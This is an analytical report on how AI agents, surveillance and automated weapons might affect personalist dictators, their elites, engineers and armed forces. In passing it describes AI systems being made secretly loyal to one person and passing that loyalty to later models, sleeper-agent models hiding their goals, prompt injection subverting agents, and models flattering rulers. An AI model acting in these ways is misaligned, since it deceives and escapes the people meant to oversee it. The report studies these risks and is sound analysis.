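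The share of government operations that AI agents perform is a poor measure of a ruler's independence, because the people who can bring him down are mostly security chiefs, guard commanders and others near the top. A government could automate every passport renewal and tax refund without making its ruler any safer from them. Such automation would weaken the slower kind of resistance that Nagawa describes, since clerks cannot delay files they no longer handle. Work that needs physical force still takes people, and Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that those people can shirk or disobey even if the regime knows exactly whom it wants them to arrest.

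FedAI could still matter politically because ministries share the platform, so someone with enough access could change the instructions for AI agents in many of them at once. In a conventional government, a ruler who wants every ministry to change its behaviour has to persuade or threaten many officials.

No one person clearly has that access in the Emirates. The programme follows directives from the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Government accelerates adoption of Agentic AI*. The prime minister, who is also the ruler of Dubai, chairs the Cabinet that approved it. His son Sheikh Hamdan oversaw the addition of the 17 partners, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The president comes from Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the other two from Dubai's. If the families fell out, control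 of the agents might depend on who held the administrator accounts, or on the foreign companies that supplied the software.

### AI that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines the danger of an AI workforce with singular loyalty, meaning one that obeys a single person even against the law or an institution. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design and cyberattacks, and that can do physical work through robots. If such systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need human supporters.

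They do not expect AI to have singular loyalty by default, because legislators, courts and the public would probably press for systems that obeyed the law. In one of their scenarios, a popular president demands that government AI put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media object, but the courts give way and the president replaces the staff. In another, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.

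An established autocrat would meet less of this resistance, because his courts would not object and few officials would dare to resign in protest. But he would also gain less from AI loyal only to him, because his officials already rarely refuse illegal orders. The main benefit to him would be protection from desertion and plots, whereas an elected leader would also be rid of officials who might refuse to break the law.

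Davidson describes a related constraint in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Leaders who are concentrating power need plausible justifications for it to keep a broad group of supporters behind them. If AI did the supporters' work, these leaders could act more openly in their own interest. Forethought adds that after a coup the new ruler could replace even his closest allies.

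Those allies may see this coming. A security chief who knows the ruler will soon be able to replace him has a reason to act against the ruler while he still commands armed men. The ruler could therefore be in the most danger just before his AI is ready, when he has revealed his intentions but still depends on people.

He could reduce that danger by moving slowly, as Karimov did against Uzbekistan's clans. He could automate one agency at a time and divide its budget among the heads of the other agencies. Each step might also look like ordinary modernisation. In Svolik's model, allies often tolerate a power grab because they can't be sure it is one, and new software in the interior ministry would be harder to interpret than the arrest of a general. Once he had automated enough agencies, the remaining chiefs might be too weak to resist.

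### Will engineers become the new palace guard?

Gunitsky and Schneier think that a ruler who replaces his officials with AI will come to depend on the engineers who run it. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors and later auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. Engineers who maintain a surveillance system can decide which threats it flags and what information reaches the ruler. He can't evaluate their work, so he may not notice if they alter the system.

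Gunitsky imagines how this might matter in a mutiny like the one in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay alerts for a few hours or switch off a recognition system. They could help bring down the ruler without taking part in an attack, as the Praetorians did when they abandoned Nero for a rival.

Russia's treatment of its IT workers gives this argument some support. Besides granting them the privileges already described, the government exempted them from the mobilisation that Putin ordered in September 2022. An AI system needs only a few engineers, but Gunitsky argues that Russia protected so many because a regime can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to keep the whole profession.

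The privileges show that Russian engineers had bargaining power, but not that they threatened Putin. The government was trying to stop them from emigrating, and it would have wanted to keep them for banks and telephone networks even without AI. Unlike the Praetorians, engineers are also unarmed. They may have a common organisation that would help them plot, but they need an armed partner unless they run automated weapons.

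A ruler can also apply old coup-proofing methods to the engineers behind his AI system. He could have two teams of engineers report on each other, as Karimov did with his security services. He could also require two people to approve every change, and keep the engineers who build the system away from those who operate it. These precautions would make sabotage harder, but if the two teams gave him conflicting reports, he might not be able to tell which was right.

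It is harder to say whether the ruler will still need engineers to maintain the AI. AI agents can already write, test and repair software, and they are getting better at it. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need a small human staff for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced in the summer of 2026 that the systems would soon run themselves. If AI can maintain AI, fewer people will probably be in a position to betray the ruler.

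Suppose that each engineer could sabotage the system alone and has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 100 engineers, the chance that at least one sabotages it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. With 10 engineers, it is about 1 percent. In the worked example, cutting the number of engineers from 100 to 10 would take q from above 0.0625 to below it, and the ruler with more to lose would again gain more from replacing his officials. But the calculation leaves out conspiracies, and ten engineers can plot together more easily than a hundred. Each of the ten would also be harder to replace.

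Even with no engineers, someone would have to give the AI its instructions. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could replace his staff with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, perhaps including military systems. Davidson says on AXRP that the plotter might need only about 10 percent of the systems to be loyal to him, if the others were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

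Forethought mainly worries that someone could use this method to seize power from an elected government, but it would also work against a dictator. A personalist ruler who appointed a single trusted engineer to oversee his AI would give that engineer an unusually good opportunity to replace him. He could avoid this only by understanding the system himself or having several people check it. The claim about digital praetorians is therefore strongest for the next few years, while AI still needs many skilled people. After that, the danger may come from one or two people with privileged access.

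### Are AI agents reliable subordinates?

Even if the engineers are loyal, the AI may not do what the ruler wants, though in some ways it could serve him better than officials do. An AI model has no fear of prison, so it might have given the honest deadline that Iraq's centrifuge expert was afraid to give. But models trained on people's approval tend to give answers that users want to hear. If the ruler had a model retrained whenever he disliked its advice, its answers would soon flatter him as his officials do. The model would also rely on the information people gave it, so a governor who invented his harvest figures could mislead an AI adviser as easily as a human one unless it had another source, such as satellite images.

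An enemy can't bribe an AI agent but may be able to trick it. Agents read emails, documents and websites, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Developers train models to resist this, but the safeguards sometimes fail, as they apparently did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. A plotter who found a similar trick could use it on every agent that ran on the same model.

Copies of one model can share a flaw, so the risk differs from that of human betrayal even when the average number of failures is the same. Suppose that each of 1,000 officials has a 1 percent chance of failing the ruler in a crisis, independently of the others. About ten will fail him, and the rest can probably cover for them. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one model do those jobs, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that appears in a crisis. There is then a 99 percent chance that no copy fails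 and a 1 percent chance that they all do. Officials can also fail together, as Assad's soldiers did in 2024, but usually because they see others giving up. Copies of a model can fail together without any such signal. Using several different models would spread the risk but take more engineers.

The most serious possibility is that a model pursues its own aims and hides them. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real goals until they have a chance to act on them, and Forethought warns that these could be very hard to detect. Forethought accepts that a person might use AI to seize power without realising it is misaligned, and that the AI might later take power itself. An openly disobedient model would be less dangerous, because the ruler would probably not put it in charge of anything.

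A personalist ruler may be worse than other leaders at noticing these faults. He tends to promote people for loyalty, and engineers take a personal risk if they warn him that his favourite project is unsafe. If he hears the warnings, he might keep humans rather than AI in posts where a failure could end his rule, such as command of the palace guard, but those are also the posts where he has most to fear from a human subordinate.

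## Would personalist rulers use AI surveillance differently?

AI can help a ruler watch the public as well as his officials. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that protest has become a greater danger to dictatorships. Between 1946 and 2000, coups brought down about a third of the 198 regimes that fell, and protests brought down 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9 percent and protests for 23 percent. These figures leave out coups that replaced only the leader.

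Every dictator therefore has a reason to want AI surveillance. A personalist ruler might still use it differently, because he may be more willing to repress people and his security services may be worse at identifying his actual opponents.

### Do personalist rulers repress more?

On average, personalist rulers repress more. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, measured personalism by degree and found that repression increases as a dictator gathers personal power. Chin and colleagues similarly found that personalised security forces treat protesters more harshly. Their study of 181 protest campaigns in 81 countries accounted for how repressive each government had been in the three years before the campaign, so the result does not simply reflect brutal governments remaining brutal. The effect came from the ruler's control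 of the security forces, not from his control of a party. Part of the link may still come from how the index measures personalism, because it counts purges of officers.

Loyal forces also let a ruler act before a protest grows. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan from its independence in 1991, purged the security services he inherited from the Soviet Union and gave the main posts to members of his clan. When a few hundred people protested in July 1995, his forces dispersed them before others could join. Political scientists call this preventive repression. AI surveillance is most useful for this kind of repression because the police have to know whom to stop.

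However, strong elites do not always restrain a ruler. They may push him towards violence against outsiders to protect their own posts and property. *Dictatorships and the Globalization of Repression* (2020) points out that dictatorships are as violent today as during the Cold War, and starts its explanation with the threat globalisation poses to their elites. Argentina's junta, whose members could constrain their leader, killed thousands of civilians after 1976. In 1989, several elders of the Chinese Communist Party urged Deng Xiaoping to use force against the protesters in Beijing, and the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, lost his post for opposing it.

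A ruler who no longer depends on his elite may lose colleagues who wanted more violence as well as those who wanted less. The statistical results suggest that the loss of restraint usually matters more, but they are averages, and a party or junta that feels threatened can be as violent as any personalist ruler.

### Digital repression across dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* combines six expert ratings into an index for 2000 to 2017. The ratings cover how much a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, how much it filters and shuts down the internet, and whether it has created social media platforms that it controls. Dictatorships scored higher than democracies, and higher than would be expected from their technical capacity. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, had little technical capacity but repressed heavily, since shutting down the internet takes little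 skill.

The ranking of dictatorships shows no obvious pattern by regime type. North Korea and Turkmenistan had the highest average scores, but party-led China and the Saudi monarchy were also in the top ten. Russia was near the middle, and Belarus was close to the bottom, although Alexander Lukashenko had dominated it since 1994. Personalist rulers may repress more in general, but over those years some did so with little digital technology.

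When a dictatorship increased its digital repression, protest became less likely the following year. In Cambodia, Hun Sen's government temporarily blocked Facebook after a disputed election in 2013, closed some internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for hostile posts. Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government also used a lot of ordinary force, so it is unclear from this case how much the digital measures contributed.

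Governments that used more digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment, which suggests that surveillance helps the police choose victims rather than replacing violence. Regimes with more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

New technology also helps protesters organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) formally models both effects and concludes that technology may strengthen authoritarian control once preventive repression is taken into account. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's score on their digital repression index rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They think AI is a large part of the reason, because cheaper models let states with few skilled staff search through messages, bank records and location data. The rise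 can't confirm that, since many governments also became more authoritarian over the same years.

### Why rulers who fear coups have poor intelligence

A security service that is good at watching the public tends to be unified and to recruit from every part of society. That makes it dangerous to a ruler who fears a coup, because its chief would control a large force with contacts throughout society. Such a ruler is safer with several rival agencies whose officers come from a narrow group he trusts.

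The political scientist Sheena Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, argues that this protection makes repression cruder. Officers from one clan or region have few informants in other communities, so they find it harder to identify people organising against the regime. Their social ties and incentives also encourage them to escalate violence. In an interview with Columbia University's Weatherhead East Asian Institute, Greitens contrasted Taiwan, where violence fell during the 1950s, with the Philippines, where it rose steadily under Ferdinand Marcos.

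Luo and Casey (2017), in *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police*, caution that the organisation of the security services is only one cause of repression. Marcos, for instance, was fighting communist and Muslim insurgencies, which would probably have led to violence however he organised his security services.

If Greitens is right, personalist rulers have more to gain from AI surveillance than rulers with effective secret police. Software can read messages from districts where officers have no personal ties. It also needs far fewer people. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* cites an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, a ratio few dictatorships could match.

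But the fear of coups would also affect how the ruler set up the AI. If one agency could search everyone's messages, bank records and movements, its chief could use the system to find allies for a plot or to blackmail the ruler's family. A cautious ruler might give rival agencies separate systems, but then one would hold a suspect's phone records and another his bank records. To combine them, the ruler would need a central system that he controlled himself, and he would again have to trust its engineers.

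*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems, including Russia's Sfera and one that China uses in Xinjiang. It finds that centralised systems under the executive often escape formal oversight, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that it is hard to hold anyone to account. This is another drawback of divided systems in countries where courts or legislators can still object. A personalist ruler does not have to worry about oversight in either case, so he can choose between a centralised and a divided system according to his fear of a coup.

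### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China, a party state. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined procurement records with 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott.

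When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the police bought most of it in places that were already restless. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and the police have no control over it. They estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce and tested whether it produced less where the police already had more AI:

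unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI) + other terms

Where the police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised it by 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half instead of a quarter. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, so differences in how modern local governments were probably do not fully explain the result.

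The evidence is good but not conclusive. Nobody controlled the weather, but people did decide how much AI each prefecture had, so prefectures with more AI may have differed in other ways that the tests missed. In two of the four versions, the estimate meets only a loose standard of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

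*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examined what local governments did with better information. China built a police surveillance system called the Golden Shield in stages, starting with databases and internet monitoring and later adding street cameras. Xu compared counties that had completed a stage with those that had not. Completing the first stage raised spending on public security by 3.6 to 11.6 percent, depending on the method. In counties that piloted the cameras, the police took about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 per county.

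Welfare spending also grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to buy support with public services for everyone. Once he can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared, either because the police had already jailed most of the activists or because the rest had learned to hide.

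Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite this technology. Dissent might have risen faster without AI, so this is consistent with the weather study, but it shows that surveillance has not come close to ending protest.

These results may not carry over to a personalist regime. Chinese surveillance also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which the party built up over decades. A ruler who has severely weakened his party and ministries could buy the same cameras and get less from them. But Carrozza and colleagues argue that ready-made systems make the biggest difference to governments that could never have built China's apparatus. Such systems are becoming easier to buy, partly because of repression in China.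 Beraja and colleagues found that a firm was about three times as likely to start exporting after it won a police contract in a restless area. Evidence from outside China is less direct. The cross-country link between digital repression and protest is consistent with the Chinese results, but it mainly concerns control of the internet and social media.

### The false-alarm problem

Recognising a known activist in a crowd is easier than finding an unknown plotter in a whole population. Real plotters are so rare that most alarms will be false, as in the search for disloyal officials.

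Suppose the police screen a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It will find about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

More processing power could change this, though, if the police used it to check the results. A second, equally accurate test whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first would clear 99 percent of the 10,000 and leave about 100. A third such test would leave about one. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more careful one.

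The difficulty is making the checks' mistakes unrelated. One model might wrongly flag a man because he often phones his cousin, a dissident. A second model that reads the same phone records will probably make the same mistake. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten of the people wrongly flagged at first would be wrongly flagged by every later check too.

| Stage | Real threats still flagged | False alarms if mistakes are unrelated | False alarms if 10% fool every check |
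|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Second check | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Third check | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

In that case, a third check of the same information hardly helps, and the police need new information to do better. Cheap AI could supply some of it. AI agents can read years of messages from 10,000 people, which human analysts cannot, and compare them with bank and travel records. An agent could also pose as a fellow dissident online and see how the suspect replies, as undercover officers do. AI follow-up would therefore probably be partly independent of the earlier checks, and would remove many of the false alarms.

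AI would help less with threats that the first screening missed. Careful plotters leave their phones at home and talk in person, so they may not appear in the data. Citizens also change their behaviour once they know what the police look for, so a model trained on last year's dissidents becomes less accurate.

The police may not even know how accurate their system is. When secret police arrest someone for a crime he has not yet committed, they can't find out whether he would have committed it. If the prediction was wrong but officers force a confession, they will record the arrest as a success, and engineers who train the next model on those records will teach it to repeat the mistake.

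### Would a personalist ruler care about false alarms?

A ruler with enough police may be able to tolerate ten thousand false alarms. At East Germany's ratio, a population of a million would have about 15,000 spies, more than one for each false alarm. But a ruler who bought AI to manage with fewer people would not have that many spies.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that false alarms also hurt a regime by creating grievances and by teaching people that obedience won't keep them safe. The second effect may be weaker than it seems. In the example, almost everyone the system flags is innocent, but it flags 99 percent of opponents and only 1 percent of obedient citizens. If the police punish everyone it flags, anyone thinking of joining the opposition still has a strong reason not to. That reason would weaken if the police flagged 30 percent of obedient citizens, because staying out of politics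 would no longer offer much safety.

Some personalist rulers have not cared about accuracy. In 1937 Stalin's secret police gave each region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps, and local officers had to find enough names. No court or party committee could make Stalin stop. A regime also does not need accurate AI to frighten people, since citizens may censor themselves just because they believe the system sees everything.

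Grievances are harder for a ruler to ignore, even if nobody can veto his decisions. If each of the 10,000 people wrongly flagged has four close relatives, the police will have given 50,000 people, or 5 percent of the population, a reason to hate the regime. Some will be army officers or their families. The ruler could exempt his commanders' families from the system, but then he would not be watching the people best placed to overthrow him.

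A personalist ruler may also learn about the system's mistakes too late. Officials who fear him will report that the system works, just as Saddam Hussein's scientists hid their delays. A party leader has the same problem, but colleagues with their own sources of information have some chance of correcting him. A personalist ruler would probably accept more false alarms than other dictators, because fewer people can object and he hears less about the damage.

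### Russia, China and Iran

Russia is the most personalist of the three countries that Anastasopoulos and Lian discuss. In 2019 the activist Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in the Moscow metro, and the authorities used its surveillance system to identify him. This was the easier task, since the police already had a suspect and only had to find out who he was. Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that using mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. By then Russia no longer recognised the court, and no domestic court constrained Putin, so the ruling did little to help people in Moscow.

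China is still a party state, though Xi Jinping has gathered much of its power. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and people with red codes could be confined at home. In 2022, savers in Henan province who planned to protest after rural banks froze their deposits found that their codes had turned red. Local officials had apparently changed the codes to stop them travelling. The party's discipline inspectors in the provincial capital later punished five officials for it. The inspectors were acting for the party rather than the savers, but in a more personalist state there might have been nobody to punish the officials unless the ruler himself objected.

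That November, protests against the lockdowns spread to many cities, and some protesters held up blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything the censors could ban. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions, while the police tracked down some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as an example of a regime that set its threshold too strictly and then had to loosen it abruptly. But the health codes are weak evidence about predicting dissent, because the government designed them to control a virus and also had economic reasons to end the lockdowns. The case is better evidence of how easily officials can turn a system built for another purpose against protesters.

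Iran is somewhere between the other two. Ali Khamenei had been supreme leader since 1989 and commanded the armed forces, but the Revolutionary Guards and the senior clergy had power of their own. After the 2022 protests, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who did not cover their hair, but many women kept defying the law. In January 2026, millions protested in all 31 provinces, the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

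The three systems were used for different purposes, so the cases cannot show what difference personalism made. Together they suggest that surveillance works best against individuals. It let authorities find Glukhin easily and keep some of the Henan savers at home, but it did not stop large protests in China or Iran.

### Who carries out the arrests?

Even a perfect alert has no effect unless someone acts on it, and the people who make the arrests can refuse, as Lian argues. But with better surveillance, officers who do not want to arrest their neighbours can no longer claim that they could not find them, so they must either obey the ruler or refuse openly.

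A personalist ruler may be better placed here than other dictators, because his favoured officers would have poor prospects under any successor. Belarus shows how much loyal enforcers can do without sophisticated surveillance. Lukashenko filled his security forces with loyalists and made his eldest son, Viktar, his security adviser. After mass protests began in 2020, his forces arrested at least 30,000 people, and Chin and colleagues quote a report that the forces showed no sign of wavering. They also cite a former mercenary in Libya, who recalled that protesters were easy to disperse because his unit would kill a few people at the front and the rest would run away.

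AI can reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs if it identifies opponents early and accurately. Suppose a team of four officers can make two arrests a day. The team would need eight weeks to arrest the 110 people still flagged after an independent second check, but almost 14 years to arrest the 10,000 flagged by the first screening. Accurate AI could therefore let a ruler rely on a few trusted men instead of a large force in which some officers might refuse orders.

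A year after Chinese police forces bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, according to Beraja and colleagues. The desk officers still have to interpret the results and send someone out.

A government can also punish people without sending anyone. It can freeze a bank account, cancel a passport or turn a health code red, and software can do this to thousands of people at once. Such penalties weaken Lian's argument only partly, because somebody still has to turn people away at the station or the border. They also work only on people who have something to lose by disobeying. Cancelling train tickets will not disperse a crowd that is already in the street, so the ruler then needs people who are willing to use force against it, or machines that can.

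## What would AI change about a personalist ruler's wars and armed forces?

Armed machines would matter to a personalist ruler in foreign wars as well as in controlling the streets at home. Personalist rulers start more wars than most other leaders and lose more of them. They often weaken their own armies to prevent coups, and their subordinates hide bad news from them. AI could ease both problems but could also make a ruler bolder.

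### Which dictators start wars?

Jessica Weeks used her four types of dictatorship to study international conflict in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). Bosses and strongmen are the personalist types. In a machine, the party elite can remove the leader, and in a junta, fellow officers can. For pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, Weeks recorded whether one was the first to threaten or use force against the other.

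In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016), Reiter, Downes and colleagues review Weeks's book, and Weeks replies. Weeks found that bosses, strongmen and juntas started disputes more often than democracies did, but machines did not. Weeks also studied who won wars from 1921 to 2007. *Why Putin is Losing* (Koning, 2022) reports that personalist rulers lost 56 to 73 percent of the wars they started, compared with 26 to 28 percent for democracies and for dictators whose elites constrain them.

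Weeks explains both results by weak accountability. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat picks his wars carefully, and in an interview, On Wisconsin's *Jessica Weeks*, she says that party bosses can make a leader as careful as voters can. Suppose that victory is worth G to a leader, that his chance of winning is p, that defeat would cost him his office with probability r, and that losing office would cost him L. Ignoring the other costs of fighting, war is worthwhile for him if:

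p > rL / (G + rL)

Suppose two leaders would each gain 10 points from winning a war. A party leader has an 80 percent chance of losing office after a defeat and would lose 20 points if that happened, so he needs at least a 62 percent chance of winning to make war worthwhile. A personalist ruler has only a 20 percent chance of losing office after a defeat, but he would lose 40 points because he is more likely to end up in prison or dead. He needs only a 44 percent chance of winning. Since he accepts worse odds, he will fight more wars and lose a larger share of them.

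The evidence on what happens after a defeat fits this account. Weeks found that bosses and strongmen were far more likely than other leaders to stay in power after one. MacKinnon (2023), in *An End to the War Doesn't Mean the End of Putin*, reports research by Sarah Croco and Weeks which found that highly personalised rulers had mostly stayed in power after their wars since 1919, however badly those wars went. The main exceptions are rulers whose enemies invaded and removed them. Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979, and American forces removed Saddam Hussein in 2003.

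Fear of losing office can also push a leader into war. Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers, argues that a leader who expects his colleagues to overthrow him may gamble that winning a war will save him. He thinks this happened in Argentina in 1982, when General Leopoldo Galtieri feared that Admiral Jorge Anaya would turn on him unless he invaded the Falkland Islands. Weeks replies that members of the junta had wanted to invade before they came to power.

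The results for juntas are the weakest, because juntas fought only eight wars in the data and Japan fought four of those. Another reviewer, Alex Weisiger, notes that if Weeks had counted Japan's wars differently, juntas would have looked about as unsuccessful as personalist rulers. The contrast between personalist rulers and machines rests on more cases, but Weeks's four types leave out 1,446 country-years of other stable dictatorships, most of them monarchies, and some of these might count as machines. More than 60 percent of the machine years come from communist states, whose ideology might have made them cautious. Weisiger's preliminary check suggests that this doesn't explain the result, since the non-communist machines seemed to account for most of it.

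### When a ruler thinks he is protected

A new technology may encourage a ruler to take risks even if he never uses it. *When personalism matters* (2024) studies states with nuclear latency, meaning they can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium but have not built a weapon. Other governments may hesitate to attack such a state because it could respond by building a weapon.

For an average pair of countries between 1945 and 2000, latency raised the chance that a state would start a dispute in a given year from 0.015 to 0.021 percent, an increase of about 40 percent. The effect grew with the leader's personalism, but it was distinguishable from zero only for leaders who scored above about 0.66 on an index from 0 to 1, and only by a loose statistical standard. The article's explanation is that personalist rulers are already inclined to use force, and that nobody around them can question their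 belief that latency will protect them. The data do not measure what any ruler believed, so the part about belief remains a theory.

A ruler might put similar faith in AI-run air defences or a large fleet of drones. He could be wrong about how well they would work, and few of his officers would want to tell him. No comparable study of military AI exists.

### Coup-proofing and its cost in battle

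Personalist rulers lose wars partly because of coup-proofing, which means arranging the armed forces to make a coup harder. According to Downes, the usual measures are replacing able officers with loyal ones, creating several rival forces, stopping neighbouring units from talking to one another and allowing little realistic training. Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* that dictatorships facing serious coup threats waste their military power in this way, while those without such threats can fight as well as democracies. She examines promotions, training, command and the handling of information, according to War on the Rocks.

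Iraq's war with Iran shows how much these practices matter. In 1980 Saddam Hussein had an army designed mainly to prevent coups. He invaded Iran that September, when Iran's forces were in disarray after the revolution, and still failed to win. By mid-1982 Iran had retaken most of the territory it had lost, and in February 1986 it captured Iraq's Faw peninsula.

Saddam then gave his commanders more freedom, enlarged the Republican Guard and had his troops rehearse their attacks at length. In April 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats to him. He remained a personalist ruler, so personalism alone can't explain his earlier defeats. A ruler can relax his coup-proofing when he thinks losing the war is a greater danger than a coup.

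Punishment can also make generals worse at their job. In the formal model in *Rulers and Generals*, a ruler judges his generals' competence by the results of their battles. A general may learn whether conditions favour an attack. If he expects severe punishment if he loses his command, he may ignore what he has learned and do what any other general would do, so that the ruler learns less about his competence from the result.

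AI might make coup-proofing less damaging to an army, because a ruler could isolate the generals from one another and still have an effective force. Tank, artillery and air commanders normally have to know each other, share plans and practise as a group before they can attack together, and officers who can do that can also organise a coup. Software could coordinate the same attack while the commanders remained strangers. Engineers can also train much of a drone's software in simulation, without assembling brigades near the capital.

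This works only while the machines can communicate. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals, which cuts drones off from their operators. A more autonomous drone can continue without a signal, but it follows its earlier instructions and nobody can correct it. The ruler faces the same choice as with human commanders, who fight better but are harder to control when they can act on their own judgement.

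He may also buy the wrong equipment. Koning suggests that rulers like Vladimir Putin favour impressive weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, over less visible logistics. A ruler could make the same mistake with armed robots, which would look good in a parade, and his officials may not tell him if he lacks the batteries to run them.

A personalist ruler's enemies can also automate their forces. In the interview *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders* (Hendrix 2026), Feldstein, a political scientist, credits drones in particular with helping Ukraine hold its front line. Ukraine could draw on commercial and open-source technology, whereas the closed, government-funded research of the Cold War would have been out of its reach. So automation doesn't necessarily give an aggressor an advantage, even if it makes his own army less of a threat to him.

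### Soldiers who refuse to fire

A ruler may gain more from armed machines at home than in a foreign war. One commander's refusal rarely stops a protest from being suppressed. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The party replaced him, and in early June the 38th fired on crowds as it advanced into the city.

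Refusal becomes decisive when it spreads, or when the government can't replace the unit that refuses. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha Group did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Nicolae Ceauşescu fell in 1989 when his army as a whole stopped firing. Personalist rulers have a particular reason to worry about refusal, because Chin and colleagues found that personalised forces defect more often once a protest has begun.

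A machine that obeyed its orders would remove this danger. It could also be less capable than one built for war, since an unarmed crowd can't jam its signals or shoot it down. A government could therefore automate the suppression of protest well before it could automate an army.

Drones still need people, however. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, most of whom maintained it or analysed its pictures. Small drones need far fewer. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer let three people operate a group of three drones, a job that would otherwise take nine. The operators still decided whether to strike.

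But a ruler can keep human operators if he chooses them carefully. Suppose the capital has a garrison of 20,000 soldiers, of whom only 5 percent would reliably fire on a crowd. Those 1,000 soldiers could not hold the city on foot. If each could direct ten armed drones, they would control 10,000 drones, and the ruler could keep the other 19,000 soldiers in barracks.

The other people involved would have some power over the ruler. If one mechanic looked after five drones, a force of 10,000 drones would need 2,000 mechanics. Their job would be easier to accept than a soldier's because they wouldn't have to shoot anybody, but they could still resist by leaving the batteries uncharged. Drones are also bad at some tasks, such as searching buildings and guarding prisoners. If the drones killed many people, the soldiers who had stayed in barracks might turn on the regime.

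Robots that could do soldiers' other work would reduce these problems. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Technology is a bigger obstacle than price, since robots that can match people at every physical task still require major advances. Until then, automation is more likely to reduce the number of people who must be willing to shoot than to eliminate the need for them.

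### Who could seize an automated army?

A general planning a coup must persuade other officers to join him, and any of them may inform the ruler. If the army is automated, he might only need to control the system that gives the machines their orders. Forethought warns that plotters could hack autonomous weapons a state has already deployed, and may not need many. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

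The danger is greatest if one AI system commands all the armed forces. A personalist ruler would be tempted to build such a system because it would let him give orders without going through his generals. But the engineer who issued his credentials, or anyone who stole them, could do the same. If the system accepted orders only from the ruler, he would have to decide what it should do when he was ill or unreachable. A named deputy could take over the army by declaring him ill, but without a deputy the army might have no commander in a war.

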